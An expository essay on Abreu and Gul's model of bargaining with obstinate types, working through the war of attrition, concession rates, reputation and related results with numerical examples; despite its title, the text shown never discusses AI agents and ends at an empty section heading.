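# Abreu and Gul's model of bargaining with obstinate types, and what it says about commitment between AI agents

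## Obstinate types and why revealing flexibility means giving in

In game theory, a bargaining problem arises when two parties can share a surplus if they agree on how to divide it. Let the surplus be 1. Without agreement both get 0, and delay hurts both because a share is worth less the later it arrives. Examples include a firm and a union during a strike, or a buyer and a seller haggling over a house. Almost any division is better for both sides than no deal, so a theory of bargaining has to explain why they settle on a particular division and why they often take so long. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul looked for the answer in reputation. In their model, each side suspects that the other may be someone who never budges, and an ordinary bargainer can profit from that suspicion by acting like one.

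The model relies on three standard ideas, which are discounting, types and equilibrium. With discounting, a share x that arrives at time t is worth x·e^(−rt) today, where r is the bargainer's discount rate. At a rate of 10 percent a month, half the surplus in five months' time is worth about 0.30 now. A higher rate means less patience. A bargainer's type is a fact about her that she knows and the other side does not, in this case whether she can compromise at all. The other side learns about her type by watching her. Suppose the chance that she is immovable is 5 percent, and that a flexible bargainer in her place would have given in by now with probability one half. If she has not given in, the chance that she is immovable rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or 9.5 percent. After five such rounds it is 63 percent. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither side would gain by switching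 to another. Abreu and Gul use a stricter version, sequential equilibrium, in which each strategy must also remain the best choice after any sequence of moves, given what the players then believe.

### Alternating offers and the weight of a few seconds

Abreu and Gul set their theory against that of Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, where two players take turns. One proposes a division, the other accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection they swap roles. Nobody is immovable and neither side has anything to hide. Let d₁ and d₂ be the fractions of value that survive one round of delay for players 1 and 2. Whoever is answering will accept just as much as he could get by refusing and making the next proposal himself. So if player 1 gets x when she proposes and player 2 gets y when he does, then 1 − x = d₂y and 1 − y = d₁x, which gives

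x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only division that can arise in equilibrium, and that the players agree to it immediately. If both players keep 0.9 of the value from one round to the next, player 1 gets 0.53. If player 2 keeps only 0.8, player 1 gets 0.71.

Now let the rounds become very short. One more round costs next to nothing, and one might expect the timing of offers to stop mattering. It does not. Write Δ₁ for the time between a rejection by player 1 and the next moment at which player 2 can accept or reject, and Δ₂ for the reverse. When both are small, as Abreu and Gul point out, player 1's share in Rubinstein's theory is approximately

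r₂Δ₂/(r₁Δ₁ + r₂Δ₂).

Two equally patient players split the surplus evenly if each needs one second to make a counter-offer. If player 2 needs three seconds and player 1 still needs one, player 1 gets three quarters. If both become a thousand times faster, her share stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio of their response times.

Abreu and Gul object to a theory in which something so marginal settles the whole division. They admit that a critic could say the same of their own theory, which rests on a slight chance of irrationality. They reply that a slight suspicion, unlike a three-second pause, can grow close to certainty as one side watches the other hold out and updates its beliefs.

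### The obstinate type and the order of play

An obstinate type always demands a fixed share α, between 0 and 1, accepts any offer that gives her at least α, and refuses anything less. Abreu and Gul call such types "irrational", though they have in mind anything from a rule of thumb to a bargaining convention, and they made the types completely inflexible to keep the mathematics tractable. Each player i is obstinate with probability zᵢ. Each side may have several obstinate types, for example one that insists on 0.6 and another on 0.75, each with its own probability. Both players know all these probabilities and both discount rates, but neither knows whether the other is obstinate or rational. A rational bargainer maximises her expected discounted payoff and will feign obstinacy if that raises her payoff.

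Economists had long studied bargainers with private information, but mostly about how much a good is worth to them or how patient they are. When both sides have such information and both make offers, each offer is also a signal, and the models have many equilibria. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a survey of the field, explains that almost any behaviour can be sustained in equilibrium if a player who departs from it is immediately taken for the weakest possible type and treated accordingly. That threat doesn't deter an obstinate type, who makes her demand regardless. The other side therefore already expects some players to make that demand, and can't treat it as a sign of weakness when a rational player copies it.

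Player 1 moves first by making a demand α₁. If she is obstinate, she announces her fixed demand; if she is rational, she picks an obstinate type to imitate. Player 2 then either accepts or makes an incompatible demand α₂, meaning that α₁ + α₂ > 1. (An obstinate player 2 who wants no more than 1 − α₁ accepts.) If the demands are incompatible, each player can then wait or concede at any moment, and conceding means accepting the other's demand in full. Suppose player 1 demands 0.6 and player 2 demands 0.7. If player 1 concedes, she gets 0.3 and player 2 gets 0.7. If player 2 concedes, player 1 gets 0.6 and player 2 gets 0.4. If neither ever concedes, both get 0.

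Abreu and Gul argue that a rational bargainer would gain nothing from being free to make any offer at any time. This answers the objection that the model looks like a caricature of bargaining because real negotiators can make small concessions, such as coming down from 0.6 to 0.55. The argument starts from a simpler case in which only one side might be obstinate.

### When only one side may be obstinate

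Roger Myerson worked out that case in a 1991 textbook on game theory. Two players alternate offers. One is known to be rational, and the other has a small probability of being an obstinate type that insists on a fixed share. Myerson showed that as the time between offers shrinks to zero, the players agree without delay and the possibly obstinate player gets the share that the obstinate type demands. The size of the initial probability and the players' relative patience don't affect this result.

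The result closely resembles the Coase conjecture, which Ronald Coase proposed in 1972 about a monopolist selling a durable good. In *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985) describe a mineral water supplier who pumps at no cost and can change his price at any time. His customers know that he will eventually cut the price to what the least eager buyer will pay, and that the next price is only moments away. So they wait, and he can charge little more than that lowest valuation from the start. In one of their examples, half the customers value the good at 3 and half at 1, and a round of delay halves the gain from a purchase. A high-value customer who expects a price of 1 next round will pay up to 2 now, since 3 − 2 is half of 3 − 1. If a round of delay reduces the gain by only 1 percent, the same customer will pay no more than 1.02.

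In Myerson's version, the side that everyone knows to be rational has the seller's role. The obstinate type corresponds to the customer with the lowest valuation, and a rational bargainer who pretends to be obstinate corresponds to the customer with a high valuation who holds out for the low price.

Abreu and Gul adapt Myerson's proof as their Lemma 1 and extend it to any schedule in which both sides can make offers often. Suppose both players know that player 1 is rational, while player 2 demands α₂ and may be obstinate. Then for any margin ε, however small, if offers are frequent enough, player 1 gets at most 1 − α₂ + ε and player 2 gets at least α₂ − ε. For example, suppose player 2 demands 0.6, has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate, and keeps acting obstinately whether or not he is.

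Player 1 cannot hold out forever. She could have 0.4 now. Suppose she instead waits long enough for the value of any agreement to shrink to a fifth. If player 2 doesn't give in during that period, whatever she gets afterwards is worth at most 0.2 to her today. If he does, she gets at most 1. Waiting can therefore match the 0.4 only if he gives in during the period with a probability of at least one quarter. This means that each period in which he doesn't give in must multiply the probability that he is obstinate by at least 4/3. Ten such periods would raise it from 5 percent to at least 89 percent. An eleventh would raise it above 100 percent, which is impossible, so she must give in before the eleventh ends.

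The argument so far allows a very long fight. The rest of the proof rules this out by looking at the last moments before player 1 would give in. By then player 2 knows that a little more patience will bring him 0.6, so even if he is rational he will not settle for noticeably less, and player 1 can hope for only slightly more than 0.4. As the end approaches, the extra amount player 1 can hope for and what he loses by waiting for it shrink in proportion. If the two players are equally patient and the final stretch is short, player 1 will wait through the first nine tenths of it only if player 2 gives way in that time with a probability of at least one third. The same is true of the first nine tenths of what is left, and so on. Each time player 2 stands firm through one of these pieces, the probability that he is obstinate grows by at least half. Starting from 5 percent, it can do so only seven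 times, because an eighth would take it above 100 percent. But if offers come fast enough, the final stretch contains at least eight of these pieces, which is a contradiction. No final stretch of any fixed length can therefore exist once offers are frequent enough, and as they become more frequent, the moment at which player 1 gives in moves back to the beginning.

This is why the initial probability doesn't matter in the limit. If it is one in a million, it can rise 34 times instead of seven, but sufficiently rapid offers exhaust those rises too. The argument depends heavily on taking that limit. The eighth piece is a ten-millionth as long as the first, so the proof is a poor guide to how fast actual offers would have to come before anyone behaved this way.

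### When both sides may be obstinate

In the earlier example, player 1 demands 0.6, player 2 demands 0.7, and each may be obstinate. Player 1 can concede and take 0.3. If she instead offers to meet player 2 halfway by asking for 0.45, she proves that she is rational, because no obstinate type would do that, while player 2 may still be obstinate. Lemma 1 describes this situation. Player 2 keeps insisting on 0.7 and gets it, or something very close to it, almost at once, so player 1 ends up with about what she would have got by conceding. Levin (2006) writes in *Bargaining and Reputation*, teaching notes that share the paper's title, that revealing rationality "basically means admitting defeat". Both players therefore stick to their opening demands until one concedes. This makes the contest a war of attrition, in which each side loses by waiting but hopes that the other gives in first.

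Abreu and Gul state this formally in their Proposition 4, for one obstinate type on each side. As the intervals between each player's offers shrink toward zero, the probability distribution of the equilibrium outcome, meaning the division and the date of agreement, approaches that of the game where the players can only wait or concede. This holds whether the offers alternate, come simultaneously or follow an irregular timetable. In Rubinstein's theory, by the ratio given earlier, a player who replies 100 times as fast as an equally patient opponent would take 99 percent of the surplus. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, uses the same figure to show the contrast with obstinate types, where a party that makes offers 100 times as often as the other gains nothing from the extra offers, provided that many obstinate types are possible and all are very unlikely.

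When both sides might be obstinate, patience matters because the discount rates determine how readily each side concedes, and so which side has the stronger bargaining position. Patience has no influence when only one side might be obstinate.

A less welcome consequence is that nobody in the model haggles. A bargainer holds firm and then suddenly gives up everything in dispute. Wolitzky calls this prediction counterfactual, and notes that studies of offer-by-offer data, including data from eBay, find that people compromise and propose splitting the difference.

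Abreu and Gul note that, with several obstinate types on each side, the convergence result holds only if the same player makes the opening demand in every game in the sequence, because who goes first can affect the outcome. They accept this dependence because they see going first as a real feature of a negotiation, unlike a ten-second pause before a counter-offer.

The other limit concerns which types exist, and Abreu and Gul credit a referee with the example. In it, player 1's obstinate type demands 0.6 but would accept anything from 0.48 up, which is 80 percent of the demand. Player 1 would get 0.5 in Rubinstein's game, with its particular timetable of offers. If player 2 offers 0.48, the obstinate type accepts, while a rational player 1 refuses, which reveals that she is rational, and gets 0.5. Showing flexibility no longer hurts her, and because her 0.5 depends on how fast each player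 can reply, the outcome again depends on the details of procedure, at least within a range. Wolitzky describes another type for which the proof fails, one that insists on its demand until some date and then accepts any offer. An opponent who thinks this type likely enough has a reason to wait for that date, however stubborn the other side has looked so far. Abreu and Gul suggest, but do not prove, that the outcome might again be independent of procedure if the set of possible types were rich enough, with some core group of types securing the result whatever others were present.

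## The war of attrition, with worked numbers

If any change of offer amounts to giving in, a rational bargainer only has to decide when to give in. Suppose there is one obstinate type on each side, demanding α₁ and α₂. A rational player can imitate only the type on its own side, so both demands are known from the start, and the amount in dispute is α₁ + α₂ − 1. If each side demands 0.6, the amount in dispute is 0.2, and whoever gives in gets 0.4 while the other gets 0.6.

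### How fast each side must concede

In equilibrium, each side's concession has to come at an unpredictable time, and be just likely enough at any moment to keep the other side willing to wait. If player 2 knew that a rational player 1 would give in at the end of the third month, he would wait until then. Player 1 would then do better to give in now, since 0.4 today is worth more to her than 0.4 in three months.

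How often that is follows from a comparison of cost and gain. Suppose both players discount at 10 percent a month. Putting off the 0.4 costs player 1 about 0.04 a month. If player 2 gives in while she waits, she gets 0.6 and is 0.2 better off. She breaks even if the chance that he concedes is 0.2 per month, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the chance were higher, no rational player 1 would concede yet, and if it were lower she would concede immediately. In general, waiting for a short time dt costs her r₁(1 − α₂)dt and brings an expected gain of λ₂(α₁ + α₂ − 1)dt. Setting the two equal, and doing the same for player 2, gives

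λ₂ = r₁(1 − α₂)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1) and λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1).

These rates are averages over both types, because the opponent doesn't know which type he or she faces. Obstinate types never concede, so rational ones must concede faster than the average. Ekmekci and Zhang (2024), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, give the rational player's rate as λ divided by the current probability that the player is rational. In the example, this is 0.202 a month when the probability of obstinacy is 1 percent, and 0.4 when it has risen to 50 percent.

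Player 1's own discount rate does not appear in λ₁. The chance that she will concede makes it worthwhile for player 2 to wait, so his impatience determines how high her concession rate must be. As a result, in a war of attrition without obstinate types, the player who values the prize more gives up faster and so wins less often, which Wolitzky calls paradoxical. Obstinate types reverse this, because a high concession rate builds player 1's reputation faster. If most people in her position give in quickly, then a player 1 who has held out for a long time is probably obstinate.

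### Why there is only one equilibrium

Abreu and Gul show that the game has exactly one sequential equilibrium (Proposition 1), and three conditions identify it. After time 0, each player concedes at the constant rate derived above. At time 0, at most one of them concedes with positive probability. Both players' reputations for obstinacy reach certainty at the same moment, and nobody concedes after that.

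The constant rates determine how quickly a reputation grows. If player i does not concede at time 0, the chance that he or she is still holding out at time t is e^(−λᵢt). Obstinate types are always among those holding out, so the probability that player i is obstinate has by then risen from zᵢ to zᵢe^(λᵢt). It reaches 1 at

Tᵢ = −ln(zᵢ)/λᵢ.

Abreu and Gul treat T as a measure of weakness, because a player with a larger T needs longer to convince the other side that she is obstinate. Fanning and Wolitzky describe the contest as a race to a reputation of 1, in which the slower player needs a head start. She gets it by conceding at time 0 with some probability. If she does not concede then, her reputation jumps, because the other side has more reason to think she is obstinate. The two players cannot both concede at time 0 with positive probability, because each would rather wait an instant to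 see whether the other gives in.

Both reputations must reach certainty at the same time. Suppose instead that player 1 is obstinate with probability 0.01 and player 2 with probability 0.05, and that both concede at a rate of 0.2 a month, with no concession at time 0. After 15 months player 2's reputation reaches certainty, while player 1's is only 0.2. A rational player 1 now knows that her opponent will never concede, so she concedes immediately. This gives player 2 an 80 percent chance of getting 0.6, so a rational player 2 would not concede the day before. He would stop conceding some time before the end of the fifteenth month. Player 1 was waiting only because he might concede, so she would concede before he stopped. Her sudden concession would then come earlier, but the same problem would arise at that date. The problem disappears at time 0, because player 2 has no earlier moment at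 which to hold back.

Wars of attrition usually have more than one equilibrium. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, describe equilibria without randomisation that always exist, and give conditions under which a continuum of others also exists. Private information alone does not guarantee a single equilibrium. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found a continuum of asymmetric equilibria in a war of attrition with private information, and Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, report that such games generically have a continuum of this kind.

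Obstinate types rule out equilibria of this kind, such as the one in which player 1 gives in at once and player 2 never does. If player 1 might be obstinate, then a player 1 who doesn't give in at once must be the obstinate type, and a rational player 2 should concede to her immediately. Knowing this, a rational player 1 would wait that one instant, so this is no longer an equilibrium. In the ordinary war of attrition, concessions can also go on indefinitely, so there is no end point from which to work back. When each side may be obstinate, all rational players have conceded by a definite date, and that date determines the probability with which one of them must concede at the start.

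### An even match

Now suppose each side is obstinate with probability 0.01, with demands still at 0.6 and discount rates still at 10 percent a month. Each player's concession rate is 0.2 a month, and each player's T is 4.6/0.2, or about 23 months. Neither player is weaker, so neither concedes at time 0.

Each side gives in at a rate of 0.2 a month, so agreements come at a rate of 0.4 a month. Half of negotiations end within two months, and about one in seven is still going after five. Reputations grow slowly at first. The probability that a player who is still holding out is obstinate rises from 1 percent at the start to 2.7 percent after five months, 7 percent after ten and 55 percent after twenty, though only about three negotiations in 10,000 last that long.

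Each rational player expects a payoff of 0.4. She is indifferent between all the dates on which she might concede, because the chance of getting 0.6 by waiting exactly offsets the loss from delay. One of those dates is the instant after the start, when conceding brings 0.4. If the two had split the surplus evenly on the first day, each would have had 0.5.

The obstinate types do slightly worse, because they go on refusing when a rational player would concede. Sanktjohanser (2025) points out in *Optimally Stubborn* that the size of this gap depends on the length of the war, since a longer war delays the loss from being unable to concede. Here the gap is tiny. A player who met no concession in 23 months could still get 0.4 by conceding, which is worth 0.04 at the start, but there is only a 1 percent chance that the opponent holds out that long. An obstinate player therefore expects 0.3996.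 As a result, the total loss is a little over 0.2, in line with the bound of 2α − 1 that Abreu and Gul give for the symmetric case.

Very little of this loss comes from actual obstinacy. Permanent deadlock requires two obstinate players, which has a probability of 0.01², or 0.0001. Almost all the rest comes from delay, and most of the delay occurs between rational players who could have settled but instead imitate obstinate ones and wait for each other to concede. Both players are rational in 98 percent of negotiations, and by the formulas these cases account for about 97 percent of the expected loss.

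### When one side is harder to wait out

If player 2's probability of obstinacy rises to 0.05 and everything else stays the same, his T falls to about 15 months while player 1's stays at 23, so she has to concede with positive probability at the start. With equal demands and discount rates, the probability that the weaker player concedes immediately is 1 minus the ratio of the weaker player's reputation to the stronger player's (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser 2026, *Reputational Spillovers*, two-player benchmark). Here it is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8. If player 1 does not concede immediately, her reputation jumps to 0.05, and the two are evenly matched from then on.

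A rational player 2 now expects 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. A rational player 1 still expects 0.4, as in the even match, because conceding at once remains one of her best choices. The extra suspicion that player 2 is obstinate therefore raises his payoff by 0.16 and leaves hers unchanged. The expected loss of surplus drops from 0.2 to about 0.04 because a fight breaks out only one time in five, even though permanent deadlock has become five times as likely.

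Patience can do even more. Go back to a probability of 0.01 on both sides and halve player 1's discount rate to 5 percent a month. It now takes less to keep her waiting, so player 2's concession rate falls to 0.1 and his T doubles to 46 months. Fanning and Wolitzky's general formula for the initial concession, with player 2 as the weaker side, is

1 − z₂·z₁^(−λ₂/λ₁),

which comes to 1 − 0.01 × 10, or 0.9. A rational player 1 then expects 0.58. Halving her discount rate does more for her than a fivefold increase in the probability of obstinacy did for player 2. A higher initial probability gives a player a better start, but a difference in concession rates keeps adding to the gap for as long as the contest lasts.

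A greedier demand has the opposite effect. If player 1's obstinate type insists on 0.7 instead of 0.6, with equal patience again, her T rises to 46 months and player 2's to only 35. She then has to concede at once with a probability of about 0.68. She would get more if player 2 gave in, but he would get only 0.3, so he loses less by waiting. He is therefore willing to wait even if she rarely concedes, and her holding out is then only weak evidence that she is obstinate.

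In these examples, a stronger reputation never hurts a player, but it can when she has to keep up the same reputation in two negotiations at once. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central player who bargains with two opponents. In their model, everyone sees every concession, and the central player is obstinate towards both opponents or neither. If she concedes to one, she reveals that she is rational and has to concede to the other immediately.

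Suppose the central player and her two opponents all demand 0.6 in each negotiation, with a surplus of 1 in each and equal discount rates. The tough opponent is obstinate with probability 0.05, the central player with 0.02 and the weak opponent with 0.01. In two separate, private negotiations, she would expect 0.4 against the tough opponent and 0.5 against the weak one, for a total of 0.9. When the negotiations are public, she expects only 0.8 by Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's formulas. The tough opponent waits at first. Each month of holding out now delays two payments of 0.4 for her, so the weak opponent has to concede twice as fast to keep her willing to hold out. His reputation therefore grows twice as fast, and she is now the one who needs a head start. She concedes to both at time 0 with a probability of about 0.11, so the weak opponent gains a little from her dispute with the tough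 one.

### Cheaper waiting

In this model, bargainers who lose little by waiting waste just as much of the surplus as less patient ones. This follows from the formulas above but is not one of Abreu and Gul's propositions. Multiplying both discount rates by the same factor k also multiplies both concession rates by k and divides both values of T by k. The ratio λ₂/λ₁ stays the same, and so does the probability of a concession at time 0. Every later concession comes k times as early, but payoffs are discounted k times as fast, so the discounted payoffs do not change.

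In the even match, suppose both discount rates fall from 10 percent a month to 1 percent. The concession rates fall to 0.02, and T rises from 23 months to 230. The median negotiation lasts about seventeen months instead of less than two. Each rational side still expects 0.4, and the two still lose slightly more than 0.2 between them.

John Maynard Smith's original 1974 war of attrition has the same property. Nalebuff and Riley recall his result that the average loss from the time spent equals the value of the prize. If the loss per moment falls, the contest lasts longer, so the average loss stays the same. In the even match, the prize is the 0.2 by which the two demands overlap, and the players lose the same amount by waiting.

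The deduction requires both sides to become more patient in the same proportion. If only one does, the other becomes weaker and is more likely to concede at the start, as happened when player 1's discount rate was halved. The deduction also assumes that only discounting limits the wait. For example, a contest between bargainers who discount at 1 percent a month could not last 230 months if there were a fixed deadline after two years.

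## Which demand to imitate, and what the theory's tests show

In Abreu and Gul's full model, each side has several possible obstinate types, each with its own demand, and a rational player chooses which demand to imitate at the start. A higher demand earns more if the other side gives in, but it makes the other side more willing to wait. The choice also depends on what other rational players do, because a demand that many of them make is weak evidence of obstinacy.

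### Why a popular demand convinces less

Suppose player 1 is obstinate with probability 0.01, and half of the obstinate types insist on 0.6 and half on 0.75. If every rational player 1 asked for 0.75, someone who asked for it would be obstinate with a probability of only 0.5 percent. If one in ten did, the figure would be 4.8 percent. In general, the probability that a player who demands α is obstinate is

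zπ(α)/(zπ(α) + (1 − z)μ(α)),

where π(α) is the proportion of obstinate types with that demand and μ(α) is the probability that a rational player chooses it.

As a result, rational players choose at random among several demands. Suppose player 1 demands 0.6 and is obstinate with probability 0.01. Player 2 is obstinate with probability 0.05, again with half of his obstinate types at 0.6 and half at 0.75, and both players discount at 10 percent a month. If a rational player 2 always asked for 0.6, only obstinate types would ask for 0.75. A rational player 1 would then concede to 0.75 immediately, so player 2 would do better to ask for 0.75. If he always asked for 0.75, she would concede to 0.6 immediately, and he would do better to ask for 0.6. By the formulas for the war of attrition, he asks for 0.6 about 69 percent of the time and for 0.75 the rest. Player 1 then thinks he is obstinate with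 probability 3.7 percent if he asks for 0.6 and 7.9 percent if he asks for 0.75. She concedes at once with probability 0.73 to the lower demand and 0.42 to the higher one, so either demand is worth about 0.55 to him.

No other mix would work. If he asked for 0.75 more often, that demand would become less convincing and give him a lower payoff, while 0.6 would become more convincing and give him a higher one. Abreu and Gul prove in their Proposition 2 that an equilibrium exists for any finite lists of demands, and that all equilibria give the same distribution of outcomes. Player 1's mix can vary in one situation, when some of her demands are so unconvincing that a rational player 2 answers each of them with his greediest demand. If a rational player 1 chooses one of these demands more often, then in those extra cases she concedes as soon as he answers, on the same terms whichever of them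 she chose, so the distribution of outcomes doesn't change.

Their Proposition 3 covers extreme differences between the players. As player 1's discount rate becomes negligible relative to player 2's, a rational player 1 gets at least 1 − z₂ times her greediest obstinate demand, where z₂ is the probability that player 2 is obstinate. If that demand is 0.75 and z₂ is 0.05, she gets at least 0.71. The same bound applies as her own probability of being obstinate approaches 1. If z₂ approaches 0 while her probability stays fixed, she gets her greediest demand in full, as in Myerson's case where only one side may be obstinate.

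### What happens to greed when obstinacy is rare

When the players are about equally patient, the one who demands more is in a weaker position, and this disadvantage grows as obstinacy becomes rarer. Suppose both discount at 10 percent a month, player 1 demands 0.6 and player 2 demands 0.8. Player 1 then concedes at a rate of 0.1 a month and player 2 at 0.05. If each is obstinate with probability 0.01, player 2 must concede at the start with probability 1 − √0.01 = 0.9. If each is obstinate with probability 0.0001, that probability rises to 0.99. A rational player 1's expected payoff is 0.56 in the first case and almost 0.6 in the second, while a rational player 2's is 0.4 in both.

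When obstinacy is rarer, the contest lasts longer, so player 1's faster-growing reputation gains a larger lead. Player 2 can't make up for this by starting with a fixed proportional advantage. If he is five times as likely as player 1 to be obstinate, he concedes at once with probability 0.5 when her probability of being obstinate is 0.01, but with probability 0.95 when it is 0.0001.

This leads to a definite division of the surplus. Suppose player 1 demands r₂/(r₁ + r₂). Any incompatible demand from player 2 must exceed r₁/(r₁ + r₂), and so leaves her less than r₂/(r₁ + r₂). The two concession rates have the same denominator, so only their numerators matter:

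r₂(1 − α₁) = r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂) > r₁(1 − α₂).

Player 1 therefore concedes at a higher rate than player 2, whatever incompatible demand player 2 makes. When obstinacy is rare enough, player 2 concedes at the start with a probability close to 1. He could keep a greedy demand convincing by making it very rarely, but then it would hardly ever affect the outcome. By the same argument, player 2 can secure r₁/(r₁ + r₂). The two shares add up to 1, so neither player can get more.

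So equally patient players get half each, and a player who discounts at 5 percent a month gets two thirds against an opponent who discounts at 10 percent. Rubinstein's theory gives the same shares when both sides reply equally fast.

Abreu and Gul state the result in their Proposition 5 and its corollary. It requires two conditions. The first is a rich set of obstinate types, because a player can be sure only of the largest demand on her list below her limit share. If she is as patient as her opponent and her list contains only 0.4 and 0.75, she is guaranteed only 0.4. If both lists contain every hundredth from 0.01 to 0.99, the loss from delay is at most about 0.04 in the limit.

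The second condition is that both probabilities of obstinacy vanish at the same rate. Suppose instead that, with the earlier demands of 0.6 and 0.8, player 2's probability is always the square root of player 1's, such as 0.01 against 0.0001. The two sides are then evenly matched however rare obstinacy becomes, and the greedier player never has to concede at the start. The limit shares therefore depend on two very small probabilities staying in proportion, and nothing in the model explains why they should.

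### The symmetric case and other exceptions

In a 1995 working paper that Abreu and Gul discuss, Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found that delay can persist even as the probability that a player is obstinate goes to zero. Their two players have the same discount rate and the same list of obstinate demands. Rational players choose demands as close to compatible as the list allows, so in the limit they imitate only the lowest demand α above one half. Together they still lose 2α − 1 of the surplus to delay, as in the even match with one type on each side.

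Abreu and Gul reply that this case is not generic, meaning that almost any small change in the numbers removes it. A tie requires r₁/(1 − α₁) to equal r₂/(1 − α₂) exactly. They prove in Proposition 6 that if no pair of obstinate demands satisfies this equation, delay disappears in the limit even when the lists are short. One side then gets a demand from its list and the other gets the remainder.

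The reply is correct about the limit, but outcomes can approach it extremely slowly as the probability of obstinacy falls. Suppose both sides demand 0.6, each is obstinate with probability z, and player 2's discount rate is 11 percent a month while player 1's is 10. The players are no longer evenly matched, and player 2 concedes at the start with probability 1 − z^(1/11). This is only 0.34 when z is 0.01, and two rational players still expect to lose 0.13 of the surplus between them. When z is one in a million, it is 0.72. For player 2 to concede at once 99 times in 100, z would have to be 10⁻²². Bargainers who are nearly alike therefore lose much of what identical bargainers lose, at any probability of obstinacy we could hope to observe.

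Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026, Proposition 3) also prove that the central player's loss from negotiating with two opponents in public does not vanish as the probabilities of obstinacy approach zero, if the ratios between them stay fixed. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, dividing all three by a thousand leaves her loss at 0.1. However, their model gives all three players the same discount rate and the same demand, so it belongs to the class Abreu and Gul call non-generic. The result does not establish that the loss would persist between players who differ in patience.

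Compte and Jehiel (2002) showed in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* that outside options can remove the incentive to feign obstinacy. Suppose the obstinate type on each side demands 0.6, and each player can leave at any time and get 0.45 elsewhere. A player who became convinced that her opponent was obstinate would leave, because he offers her only 0.4. Pretending to be obstinate would therefore drive her away instead of making her concede. Both rational players reveal that they are rational as soon as they can, and they settle as they would if neither could be obstinate. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that this argument is strongest when there are only a few obstinate types and they are greedy. With a rich set of types, rational players make moderate demands, and accepting such a demand is usually better than leaving.

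Fanning and Wolitzky also describe a model by Fanning in which delay persists despite a rich set of types. Both players know the date on which their costs of waiting may change, for instance because of an election, but not whether those costs will rise or fall. Each makes an aggressive demand and waits, hoping the other will turn out to have high costs. Proposing a compromise would only make waiting more attractive to the opponent, who could still accept it later.

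### Where obstinate types come from

All these results take the list of obstinate demands as given. Kambe (1994), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment*, avoided this assumption by letting bargainers become attached to demands they choose themselves. Everyone starts out rational, but after the opening demands there is a probability zᵢ that player i becomes unable to back down. The opponent can't see whether this has happened, and can't infer it from the demand, since the player chose the demand beforehand.

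In the equilibrium without random choice of demands, the two demands add up to exactly 1 and the players agree immediately, even if attachment is likely. They choose the division at which neither would be weaker in a war of attrition. A player who asked for more would become the weaker side and have to concede, and one who asked for less would get less. Player 1's share is

r₂ ln z₂/(r₁ ln z₁ + r₂ ln z₂).

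If the players are equally patient, and player 1 becomes attached with probability 0.01 and player 2 with probability 0.0001, player 1 gets two thirds. If both probabilities approach zero at the same rate, the formula gives the same limit shares as Abreu and Gul's model, even though obstinacy arises quite differently in the two models.

The agreement between them depends on when a player finds out that she is stubborn. In Sanktjohanser's model, stubborn players also choose their demands, but each player knows from the start whether she is stubborn. Her opening demand can then signal her type, and the problem of multiple equilibria returns. When stubborn players are rare, any feasible payoff can arise in equilibrium. This is a serious problem for the theory, because real negotiators could plausibly know their own temperament before they name a figure.

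Another approach is to ask which types would survive competition. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, assume that rational players' more sophisticated behaviour lowers their payoff, perhaps only slightly. This is enough to keep obstinate types in the population. If everyone were rational and split the surplus evenly, someone who mechanically asked for half would get the same share without that loss.

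Evolution also restricts which types can coexist. If some types insist on α, others must insist on 1 − α. Suppose some types in the population demand 0.6 and others demand 0.4. These two settle at once, but a newcomer who insisted on 0.7 would never reach a deal with either. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that the modest types thus protect the population against greedier ones. For any α above one half, a stable population can contain just two obstinate demands, α and 1 − α, alongside rational players, if being rational reduces a player's payoff by a small enough amount. The outcome can range from immediate agreement to the loss of the whole surplus.

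This weakens the case for the limit shares. Two demands are far from a rich set. All members of the population also have the same preferences and choose from the same list of demands, which is the symmetric case that Abreu and Gul set aside as non-generic. Symmetry is unlikely between two arbitrary bargainers, but it should be expected when both come from the same population.

Players may also be obstinate because they would rather have no deal than accept less than a certain share. Fanning and Wolitzky report a model by Deepal Basak in which some players have this preference. These players always demand that share, others imitate them, and the unique equilibrium is again Abreu and Gul's war of attrition.

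### What a bargainer can guarantee

An equilibrium assumes that each side correctly predicts the other's strategy, which is a strong assumption for strangers in a negotiation. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, assumes much less. Player 1 announces a plan of demands and becomes committed to it with probability ε. She knows only that player 2 is rational and that he believes she is committed with probability at least ε. Wolitzky asks how much she can guarantee herself whatever else he believes.

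The answer is 1/(1 − ln ε), which is about 30 percent of the surplus if ε is one in ten, 13 percent if it is one in a thousand and 7 percent if it is one in a million. To guarantee this share, she must start by demanding exactly that much and then raise her demand at the discount rate to make up for any delay. With ε at one in a thousand and a discount rate of 10 percent a month, her demand would reach the whole surplus after about 21 months.

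The formula follows from assuming that player 2 believes player 1 may give up everything at any moment, which is the belief that makes him hold out longest. In today's value, he loses r·e^(−rt)dt by waiting a short time dt at time t, and he would gain u if she surrendered. He keeps waiting only if he expects her to surrender at a rate of at least r·e^(−rt)/u. These rates add up to (1 − u)/u by the time her demand reaches the whole surplus. Her reputation can rise from ε to certainty only if they add up to ln(1/ε). Setting the two totals equal gives u = 1/(1 − ln ε).

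With equal patience and equal, very small probabilities of commitment, Kambe's equilibrium gives each side half. Wolitzky's guarantee is far lower and keeps falling as commitment becomes less likely. Most of the predicted half therefore comes from assuming equilibrium, and only a small part from rationality and the fear of obstinacy. When one side is infinitely more patient than the other, though, both approaches give the patient side nearly everything.

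### Evidence from the laboratory

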